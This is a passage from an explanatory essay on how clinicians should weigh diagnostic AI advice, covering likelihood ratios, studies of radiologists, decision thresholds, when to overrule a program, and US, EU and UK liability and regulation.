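This multiplication is correct only if the program's output adds something to what she already knows. Suppose 2% of all chest pain patients in her department have a clot. She has raised her estimate for this man to 30% because his pulse is fast and he had surgery last month. If the program also used his pulse and surgery, multiplying by 9 counts them twice. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 made the same kind of mistake when they added up findings that tend to occur together.

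The ratio of 9 came from a test on all kinds of patients, but the trainee needs the ratio among patients with a fast pulse and recent surgery. In that group the program will also flag many people without a clot, because they also have the features it responds to. If it flags 90% of those with a clot and 45% of those without one, the ratio is only 2, and her estimate should rise from 30% to 46%.

| Her estimate before the output | What the program used | After a flag | After no flag |
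|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Facts she has not yet considered | 16% | 0.2% |
| 30% | Facts she has not yet considered | 79% | 4.5% |
| 30% | Largely the facts behind her 30% | 46% | 7% |

If a doctor had already learned everything there was to learn from the facts the program used, its output would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would add nothing. She cannot work out the right ratio from the program's published sensitivity and specificity, but she can find out which facts it used and give its output less weight the more of them she has already taken into account.

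### What radiologists did with overlapping evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists allow for this overlap. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's history, an AI program's probabilities, or both. The program had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information about the patient. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

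By this standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer to them, but on average became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the program gave a finding a very low probability, and fell when its probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the patient's history, which the program lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

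A doctor who combined evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, for having more of it. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation with two weights, b and d:

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds without the AI)

A radiologist reasoning correctly would set both weights to 1 and use the AI's ratio among patients whose X-rays look to her like this one. The version that fitted best used the AI's ratio as if she had not looked at the X-ray herself, and gave a weight of 0.26 to that ratio (b) and 0.88 to her own opinion (d). The radiologists therefore seem to have made two mistakes. They treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, and they gave it far less weight than their own opinion.

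The two mistakes can cancel out. With these weights, a trainee who started at 30% and took the ratio to be 9 would arrive at 46%, which is right if the true ratio is 2. But this is luck, and sometimes the overlap reverses the meaning of the output. Suppose the program gives a 20% chance of a finding that only 10% of patients have. Taken alone, this output is evidence for the finding. But if a radiologist has seen a suspicious shadow, and the program usually gives such shadows a much higher figure, the 20% should make her less suspicious. The researchers estimated that the output pointed the wrong way in 22.5% of readings, and in those the radiologists did worse with the program than without it. Urging radiologists to trust the program more would have corrected one mistake but made the other more harmful.

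The weights depend on the form of the equation, which may not describe people well. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people in the United States judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. (DGP means "data-generating process", here the unknown way in which the AI reached its answers.) Two rival rules fitted their 60,252 pairs of judgements better than the equation did. Participants who were already confident barely changed their judgements when the AI agreed with them, and changed them most when it contradicted them. The participants were not doctors, and they saw only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21" instead of a probability. Whatever equation describes radiologists best, Agarwal's group found no average gain from showing them the program's output.

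### Does the new estimate change what she does?

A rise in the probability of disease from 30% to 46% matters to the patient only if it changes his care. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) defined two probabilities that determine when it should. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and base treatment on the result.

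The calculation is easiest to follow when no further test is available and only one threshold remains. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating one who does not. If the probability of disease is P, treatment is worthwhile when P × B is greater than (1 - P) × H. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the resulting formula:

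treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If the benefit of treating a patient with a clot is nine times the harm of treating one without, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of a clot is above 10%. She should therefore treat many patients who probably have no clot. The threshold also depends on the patient's own view. If he gives the harm of treatment, mainly bleeding, twice as much weight, the threshold rises to 18%.

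Suppose the trainee's thresholds are 5% for ordering a scan and 60% for treating without one. A patient at 2% does not need a scan, but if a flag from the program raises him to 16%, he does. A patient at 30% already needs a scan, and he still needs one when a flag raises him to 46%. But if she counts the same findings twice, she will put him at 79% and treat him without a scan, although he is more likely than not to have no clot. Double counting is also dangerous when the program does not flag him, because she would put him at 4.5% and send him home, when the correct figure is 7% and he needs a scan.

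Few doctors use such calculations. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the calculated thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use. The original method also assumes that a test has one fixed sensitivity and specificity, but many programs calculate a score, and someone else sets the cut-off at which it counts as a flag. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. A trainee who can see the score should also give less weight to a result just above the cut-off than to one far above it.

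### When is it worth overruling the machine?

A trainee can use a likelihood ratio to work out how much to revise her estimate of the probability of a disease, but when a program names a diagnosis, she often faces a simpler choice between its answer and her own. Suppose she and the program each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients.

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
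| Doctor right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Doctor wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If she always accepts the program's answer, she will be right 900 times, 100 more than on her own. To do better, she has to overrule it in some of the 200 cases where they disagree, and more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The program is right in 150 of those cases and wrong in 50, so the share of wrong answers she overrules must be more than three times the share of right answers she overrules.

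A doctor can overrule wrong advice more often than right advice and still do worse than if she had always followed the program. If, when they disagree, she overrules half of the wrong advice and a fifth of the right advice, she corrects 25 wrong diagnoses but rejects 30 right ones, and ends with 895 right answers. If she overrules 60% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice, she ends with 915. Even perfect judgement about the disagreements would bring her only to 950, because in the last 50 cases she and the program make the same mistake and nothing prompts her to look again.

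Physicians who used CORA, the dermatology program, gave 608 right answers in 736 decisions, but would have given 644 by accepting its answer every time. From the counts that Chanda and colleagues published, only CORA was right in 171 of the decisions, and only the physician was right in 48. To match CORA's total, the physicians would therefore have had to reject its wrong advice about 3.6 times as often as its right advice. They rejected 65% of the wrong advice and 36% of the right advice, or 1.8 times as often.

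The factor of three applies to one doctor and one program. If each were right in half of the disagreements, she would gain even if she overruled wrong advice only slightly more often than right advice. Where she is right more often than the program, she could overrule it often and still gain. A hospital can estimate the factor only if it records what the doctor thought, what the program's output was, and what the patient turned out to have.

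### The formula and the broken leg

Decades before doctors had such programs, psychologists studied the same problem using statistical formulas. In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a formula had predicted the same thing, such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole, and found that the clinicians hardly ever did better. Meehl believed that clinicians have some abilities that are practically impossible to duplicate, because they are living beings like their clients, but that prediction was not a good use of them.

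Later research largely supported Meehl. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and often about equal to clinicians in the rest. According to a later preface to Meehl's book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies.

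These studies make it hard to defend overruling a well-tested program because of a general impression, though they do not prove that a particular medical program is better than a particular doctor. Many of them concerned behaviour, and formulas have an advantage when both sides receive the same list of facts and nobody has to examine a patient. Gordon Allport, another psychologist, had objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right that the delinquent may differ from the group, but to improve on the 80% estimate, a clinician has to identify the difference and know whether it raises or lowers the risk.

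Meehl's best-known example illustrates when a doctor can overrule the machine. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick to the formula's prediction, although it may work very well for professors in general.

The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because the fact is certain, the formula did not include it, and it makes a trip to the cinema very unlikely. The trainee would have a similar reason if she discovered that the program had used another patient's blood test. But a feeling that this man "does not look like a clot" meets none of these conditions unless she can say what she has seen. If she overrules the program only for reasons like the broken leg, she will rarely reject good advice and could easily pass the factor of three, but she will soon fall below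 it if she overrules the program for every unusual detail.

Extra information does not always improve a clinician's judgement. In 1966 Sawyer reviewed studies in which clinicians had facts that the formula lacked, such as impressions from an interview, and found no evidence that they outperformed it. Agarwal's radiologists, however, did improve when they received the patient's history. The results may differ because an interviewer's impression is much weaker evidence than a fever or a laboratory result.

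### Is the machine a peer?

Philosophers have asked how far a person should change her mind when she learns that someone else disagrees. They call two people "epistemic peers" if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. On the conciliatory view, peers who disagree should both become less confident, and in the simplest version each should give the other's opinion the same weight as her own. On the steadfast view, someone who reasoned correctly from the evidence may keep her opinion.

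A diagnostic program is not a peer in this strict sense. It may have learned from far more patients than any doctor will see, but the doctor can examine this one. The strict definition matters less if someone has counted how often each of them is right. In the table of 1,000 patients, the program was right in 150 of the 200 disagreements. If the trainee knows only that she and the program disagree, she should think it 75% likely that the program is right, rather than give their answers equal weight. She needs a further reason, such as a broken leg, to prefer her own answer.

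Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens argued in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020) that the uncertainty created by disagreeing with an opaque program could undermine a doctor's authority as an expert. When two doctors disagree, they can compare reasons, and one may discover that the other has missed something. A doctor often cannot do this with an opaque program, so she has trouble judging how reliable its answer is for her patient. The argument is strongest for a program that gives only a score. A language model does give reasons, although they may not be the ones that led to its answer.

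Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022) that the doctor in charge use the program as a second opinion. She would go ahead if it agreed with her and ask another doctor if it disagreed. This would reserve colleagues' time for disputed cases and keep a person in charge of resolving them.

In the table, the first doctor and the program agree in 800 cases, and 50 of those shared answers are wrong. She would go ahead in these cases, and the colleague would decide the other 200. He must be right in more than 150 of them for the rule to do better than simply accepting the program's answer. That is hard because one doctor has usually already gone wrong in these cases, and a colleague with similar training may well make the same mistake. He has a better chance if he can examine the patient and if he forms his own opinion before he hears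 the other two.

### Working habits and the evidence for them

These arguments suggest several habits, though researchers have tested some more thoroughly than others. The first is to write down a diagnosis, and preferably a probability, before looking at the program's output. Without a starting estimate, the trainee has nothing to multiply by the likelihood ratio. If she also notes her reasons, she can see which of the facts she has already counted were used again by the program. The record also lets the hospital check how often she overrules good and bad advice.

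It is uncertain whether a doctor makes better decisions if she records her own answer before seeing the machine's. All of Chanda's physicians answered alone first, so that study could not compare them with physicians who did not. In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the model's analysis first made somewhat better final decisions, while Agarwal's group found no effect of order on the quality of the readings. The record may be useful mainly for what doctors learn from it about their own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who better judged their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Experience and unaided skill did not reliably predict who would gain.

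A doctor should also check that the patient resembles those the program was tested on. The Leeds program for abdominal pain, for example, was much less accurate at other hospitals than in Leeds. Both the likelihood ratio and how common the disease is can differ between hospitals. If specificity falls from 90% to 70%, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 9 to 3, and the flag raises an estimate of 30% to 56% instead of 79%. The trainee can notice that her patient is pregnant or much younger than the people in the test, but she cannot measure specificity from one patient, so the hospital has to measure it and give her the result.

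The doctor can look for facts that the program did not have, and she is often the only person who can. The best evidence for this is that the radiologists in Agarwal's study improved when they had the patient's history. A specific question, such as "What do I know about this man that was not in the record?", is most useful, because a general instruction to be careful does not direct her to such facts.

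A third opinion helps only if it does not share the mistakes of the first two. Asking the same language model again is a poor way to get one, because repetition cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a language model by asking it each of a large set of medical exam questions eight times. On 746 questions, all eight answers were the same, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of much harder questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The model was small, with eight billion parameters, so a leading model would probably be wrong less often. Checks by models from other companies have had better results, including the accuracy warnings that helped doctors in Pakistan.

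A program can also give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. The same study introduced ProbeGuard, a system for deciding when a unanimous answer was safe to give. It searched for evidence against the answer and had the model reconsider. The model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers under this challenge, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. Using this challenge and a check on whether the eight explanations supported each other, ProbeGuard answered a little over half of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those wrong. A doctor would have to handle almost half of the unanimous questions herself to bring the program's error rate down from 13.4% to 9%. The test used exam questions and no doctors, so it does not show whether doctors would do better than the program on the questions it left to them.

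Deferral goes further, because the system assigns each case in advance. Agarwal's group used their experimental results to calculate the best division of work for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist cost $10 per patient and the program was free. If a missed finding cost less than about $100, the program alone should decide nearly every case. As that cost rose, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about half, and in most of these they should work without seeing the program's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the program.

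The researchers did not try this policy on patients, and they warned that it might not work for generative AI. The policy also lets the program decide some cases by itself, which most hospitals do not allow. A hospital that wants a doctor to read every X-ray could still adopt part of the policy by showing the doctor the program's output only when its confidence is high.

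## Who answers in law when the advice was wrong?

If a program's advice harms a patient, a court may have to decide who pays. A regulator may already have had to decide whether the program could be sold. Courts and regulators often assume that a doctor will check the advice and can reject it.

### When a doctor's review replaces the regulator's

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016 Congress exempted part of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a program has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

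1. It is not intended to analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

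Under the first criterion, software that analyzes X-rays, mammograms or heart tracings is always a device, but a program that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt.

The fourth criterion lets the doctor's review take the place of the FDA's. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language what the program is for, what information it needs, how they built it, how it performed, and on which patients they tested it. The program should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient being treated.

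However, this criterion concerns the software's intended use, not how doctors actually use it. A developer can supply all this information to a hospital whose doctors then accept nearly everything on the screen. The physicians in Chanda's study accepted some of CORA's wrong answers even when they could see its sources.

The FDA published a final version of its guidance in 2022, revised it on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. In the new version, the agency is more lenient towards programs that give a single answer. The FDA reads the third criterion as covering lists of options, so a program that names one diagnosis or treatment fails it. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent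 hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did.

Another example is a diagnostic program that shows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely. The doctor then depends on the program's estimate of what is unlikely. If that estimate is wrong, she will not see the list that might have reminded her of another disease.

The FDA is stricter about software for urgent decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that the agency moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may escape enforcement, but the same program is a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a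 device. The guidance also cites automation bias, which it says increases when a decision is urgent.

The trainee's program would satisfy the third criterion, because it ranks several possible diagnoses. But a possible lung clot is urgent, so the program would probably fail the fourth and count as a device. If it also analysed his scan, it would fail the first. The four criteria are part of the statute, but the guidance is not binding, so a developer could argue for another reading of them.

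### Human oversight in Europe

Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body, even if a doctor can review its advice. AI that needs this assessment counts as high-risk under the AI Act of 2024, and Article 14 requires its developers to design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

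Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

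None of this applies to medical devices yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, and December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems.

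Article 14 requires more of developers than the American exemption does, because it covers the system's design as well as the information supplied with it. But it doesn't specify how to show that oversight is effective. Training doctors may not be enough, since doctors in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors even after taking a course. A developer could test whether doctors catch the system's mistakes, as that trial did, but Article 14 doesn't require such a test.

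### Which mistakes expose the doctor?

A patient who sues over a wrong diagnosis usually has to prove negligence. He must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same situation. A doctor can therefore be wrong without being negligent. If the man with chest pain dies of a clot after the trainee sends him home, his family will lose the case if most competent doctors would also have sent him home, or if a scan would have come too late to save him.

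In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how American courts would probably apply this test to a doctor who receives machine advice, depending on whether the program recommended usual care, whether its advice was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

| The program's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
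|---|---|---|
| Usual care, and right | No injury | Injury, doctor probably liable |
| Usual care, but wrong for this patient | Injury, doctor probably not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care, and right | No injury | Injury, doctor probably not liable |
| Unusual care, and wrong | Injury, doctor probably liable | No injury |

The doctor could be liable in two of the eight cells, both of which describe cases where she departed from usual care and the patient was injured. She would be liable for the same two decisions without the program. In the third row, the program's advice was better than usual care, but she can reject it with little legal risk.

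Price and colleagues concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. That wastes much of the benefit of an accurate program. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the program was right and the doctor wrong in 150 cases, and a doctor who accepts advice only when she already agrees with it would still get all 150 wrong.

The grid fits treatments best, because the advice can often be compared with an accepted drug or dose. In diagnosis, usual care is mostly a process of taking a history, considering the dangerous causes of a symptom and ordering the tests that the findings warrant. A program's warning may itself be a finding that warrants a test. If the trainee dismissed a warning about a clot without giving a reason, the family's lawyer could argue that a competent doctor who had seen it would have done more before sending the man home.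 He would not have to argue that doctors must obey programs.

The standard of care also changes over time, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that it may come to include AI. Once most emergency doctors use a certain program and act on its flags, a doctor who ignores it will be departing from usual care, and the protection described in the third row of the grid will no longer apply to her.

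A court can also find that a whole profession's usual standard of care is too low. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state held two eye doctors liable for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The test was cheap and harmless and would have led to earlier treatment. Few courts have followed this decision, but a patient could make the same argument about a cheap and accurate program that a doctor chose not to use.

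### How potential jurors judged doctors

In American malpractice trials, a jury usually decides whether the doctor met the standard of care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary people would decide. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either usual or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. The participants then judged how reasonable the decision was.

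When the AI recommended usual care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice, as the grid predicts. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving usual care did not protect her in the same way, although this was the safe choice according to the grid. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability law was unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and might even encourage them.

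In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions of the story differed in what an AI program had found on the same scan.

| The AI program | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
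|---|---|---|
| Radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist got little or no protection when an AI program had made the same mistake. When the program had found the abnormality, participants were more likely to side with the patient, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Doctors whose program raises many false alarms have particular reason to worry, because if they dismiss a correct alarm, the record will show that the program had warned them.

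Some participants also read how often the AI was wrong. This made them less likely to side with the patient, most clearly in the brain bleed case. A hospital that records a program's false alarms may therefore be protecting its doctors.

In both experiments, people read short summaries by themselves. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and lawyers, get instructions from a judge, and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims end without a trial, although lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do.

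### What the hospital answers for

A hospital generally has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can also be liable for its own negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a hospital owes patients duties of its own, beyond providing a building for doctors to work in.

A hospital's duties for a diagnostic program could include choosing it carefully, testing it on local patients, setting a sensible threshold for alarms and installing updates. A program can do worse at a new hospital, as the Leeds program did, so a court might reasonably blame a hospital that never tested its program rather than a doctor who followed it.

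Some newer rules place legal duties on health facilities and doctors. In 2026 California passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). A federal anti-discrimination rule requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the American Medical Association, which opposed this part of the rule.

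### Is the program a service or a product?

Randolph Miller, who had worked on INTERNIST-1, examined the law with the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner and the law professor Alan Meisel in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs in Clinical Medicine* (1985). There were hardly any court decisions about such programs, so they reasoned from general principles. An injured patient's case would depend largely on whether the law treated the program as a service or a product. If its advice is a service, like a colleague's opinion, the patient must prove that someone was careless. If the program is a product, its maker may be strictly liable, meaning the patient must prove a defect and an injury but not carelessness.

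A program looks more like a service than a product when a doctor can refuse its advice. MYCIN's builders modelled it on a human consultant, and nobody would call a consultant's opinion a defective product. But a program also resembles a product such as a drug or a pacemaker, because a hospital buys it ready-made and the same fault can harm patients in every hospital that uses it.

American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, but this may be changing outside medicine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot app go forward where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling in one case and did not decide whether the app was defective.

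Even if a court accepts that a program is a product, the patient must show what was wrong with it and, in many American states, that a safer design was feasible. A patient harmed by MYCIN's advice could have pointed to a rule and proposed a better one, but a patient harmed by a language model's advice may have to show how the developer could have trained it differently.

The learned-intermediary rule is another obstacle. The maker of a prescription drug or medical device usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, of its dangers, because the doctor chooses the treatment and can pass the warning on. If courts apply this rule to decision support, a developer meets its duty to warn by telling doctors about a program's weaknesses. The rule does not excuse a developer that gave the doctor a misleading description of the program, and in most states it does not defeat a claim that the design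 was defective.

FDA approval can also protect a device's maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the United States Supreme Court held that the FDA's most thorough form of approval blocks many state-law claims against the maker. Most AI devices go through a lighter review that usually does not give this protection, and programs exempt from device regulation do not have it either.

### Contracts and the cases so far

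Developers also limit their losses by contract. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts that made hospitals and clinicians responsible for errors even when they had followed the vendor's instructions. Vendors justified this on the grounds that clinicians were trained to recognize mistakes. Such a clause determines whether the hospital or the vendor bears the loss, but it doesn't normally stop an injured patient from suing the vendor, because the patient never signed it.

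A contract can still affect the patient's claim by describing who was supposed to make the decision. Josh Sampson had his heart tested at a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors. The clinic licensed its screening program from a company called HeartWise. According to the legal website Justia, his heart ultrasound results were in the "normal" range, and his mother stated that the nurse practitioner had not told him he needed further tests. On October 5, 2015, he collapsed while working on a construction project at home and died the same day. A private autopsy found that a heart condition he was born with had caused a fatal rhythm disturbance.

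Alicia Sampson sued the clinic, its doctors and HeartWise. In its defence, HeartWise described its product as a program and software that "enable doctors to evaluate their patients' heart health" (court's opinion, FindLaw copy). *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

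In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld part of the lower court's judgment, reversed part of it and sent the case back, according to Justia's text of the opinion. An appeal at that stage decides which claims can continue, not who was careless, so the court did not find the doctors liable instead. The case shows how a developer can use the doctor's final responsibility as a defence.

There are few other court decisions. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) found 51 about physical injuries involving software, most of it conventional. In the medical cases, patients typically claimed that software for managing care was defective, that a doctor had relied on a wrong recommendation, or that software inside a device such as a surgical robot had failed. Mello and Guha advised hospitals to negotiate who would bear the loss before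 buying a program, when they have more bargaining power than after an injury.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. He may be right about AI in general, but the one medical case in Bettelheim's article ended in the developer's favor. Published decisions also leave out claims that the parties settled privately.

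### The new European directive

The EU has largely settled whether software is a product or a service. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, including AI that a hospital runs over the internet. Member states must bring the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date.

The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, or if the patient shows that the maker broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a system that doctors cannot properly oversee may be presumed defective on the second ground. If the technology is so complex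 that proof is excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The directive also limits the defence that the doctor should have caught the error. Another person's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient, even if it contributed to the injury, and the maker cannot exclude that liability by contract. If the trainee follows a defective program when she should have noticed the error, the patient can still recover his full loss from the maker. The maker may then be able to recover part of that compensation from her hospital under national law.

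National law also still governs negligence claims against doctors. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a November 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office, in which only four countries reported liability standards for errors by AI systems.

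### What the profession's own bodies want

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards, adopted a position titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this position, doctors are responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. They should be able to explain why they followed a recommendation, and they fail in their professional duty if they accept one without applying their own judgement. The federation cannot bind the boards, but a board that adopts this position can act on it when deciding about a doctor's licence.

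The federation is now reconsidering how far to apply this approach. According to KFF, it convened a group in early October 2026 to draft recommendations on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no supervision by a doctor. These recommendations will not be binding either.

The AMA, a lobbying and professional organization, wants the law to put less of the burden on doctors. On October 29, 2026, it published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among doctors, developers and the organizations that deploy it. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarizes its main argument, that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of how it is developed and deployed. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the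 framework also opposes vendors' indemnification clauses, like those Koppel and Kreda described, which make the customer cover the vendor's losses.

On November 9, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted some of these ideas as policy. The association will now lobby for laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would place liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor when a defective product injures a patient. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants protection for doctors who use a tool as intended, compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, and disclosure of their products' limitations and performance. It also wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product to be liable for the resulting errors.

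The case for that last demand is strong. A doctor who must use a program and cannot check the laboratory results it relies on has little control over its mistakes. The hospital chose the program and could have tested it.

Protecting doctors who reject advice is harder to defend. In the grid, a doctor is exposed when she rejects advice that was both usual and right. The vendor did nothing wrong, because its program gave good advice, so if the new law also protected the doctor, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. Legislators could avoid this by providing that rejecting a program's advice is not negligent in itself, while still letting the patient argue that the doctor's own decision fell below the standard of care.

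The AMA represents the doctors it wants to protect, and hospitals and device makers have their own interests. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while a trade group for device makers opposes monitoring rules that would add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

The AMA and the federation published a joint report on November 12, based on their forum on accountability and responsibility for AI in medicine. It covers liability, modernizing oversight and preparing the workforce, according to NewsBreak's *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026). The boards deal with professional accountability, while the AMA is mainly trying to change legal liability, so their positions conflict less than they first appear to. A legislature could make the vendor pay for an injury and still let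 a board ask the doctor why she accepted the advice.

In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, has asked for a change in the law. According to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), the society argues that a doctor who rejects sound advice may be accused of negligence, while one who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink", the obvious person to sue, although she had little control over the program. The society blames a gap in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Courts have held that software is not a product under the Act, so the Act would probably not cover a diagnostic program sold on its own.

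Phillips also reports an argument for keeping negligence law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, points out that a court hearing a negligence claim can ask who owed the patient a duty, what standard they had to meet, and whether their failure caused the harm. The court could therefore hold the developer, the hospital or the doctor liable, depending on the facts. But the patient has to find out what each of them did, and the doctor's mistake is usually easier to identify than a fault in the program. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review product liability.

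## Should the final responsibility stay with the doctor?

A doctor does not deserve the blame just because she is often the easiest person to sue. Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for an act only if she had control, meaning that she could have acted differently, and knew what she was doing. Matthias combines these conditions in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives based on those facts.

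These conditions matter most for professional accountability, because a medical board cannot fairly reprimand a doctor for something she could not have known or prevented. Legal liability does not always require them, as when a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product.

### Can a busy reviewer meet the conditions?

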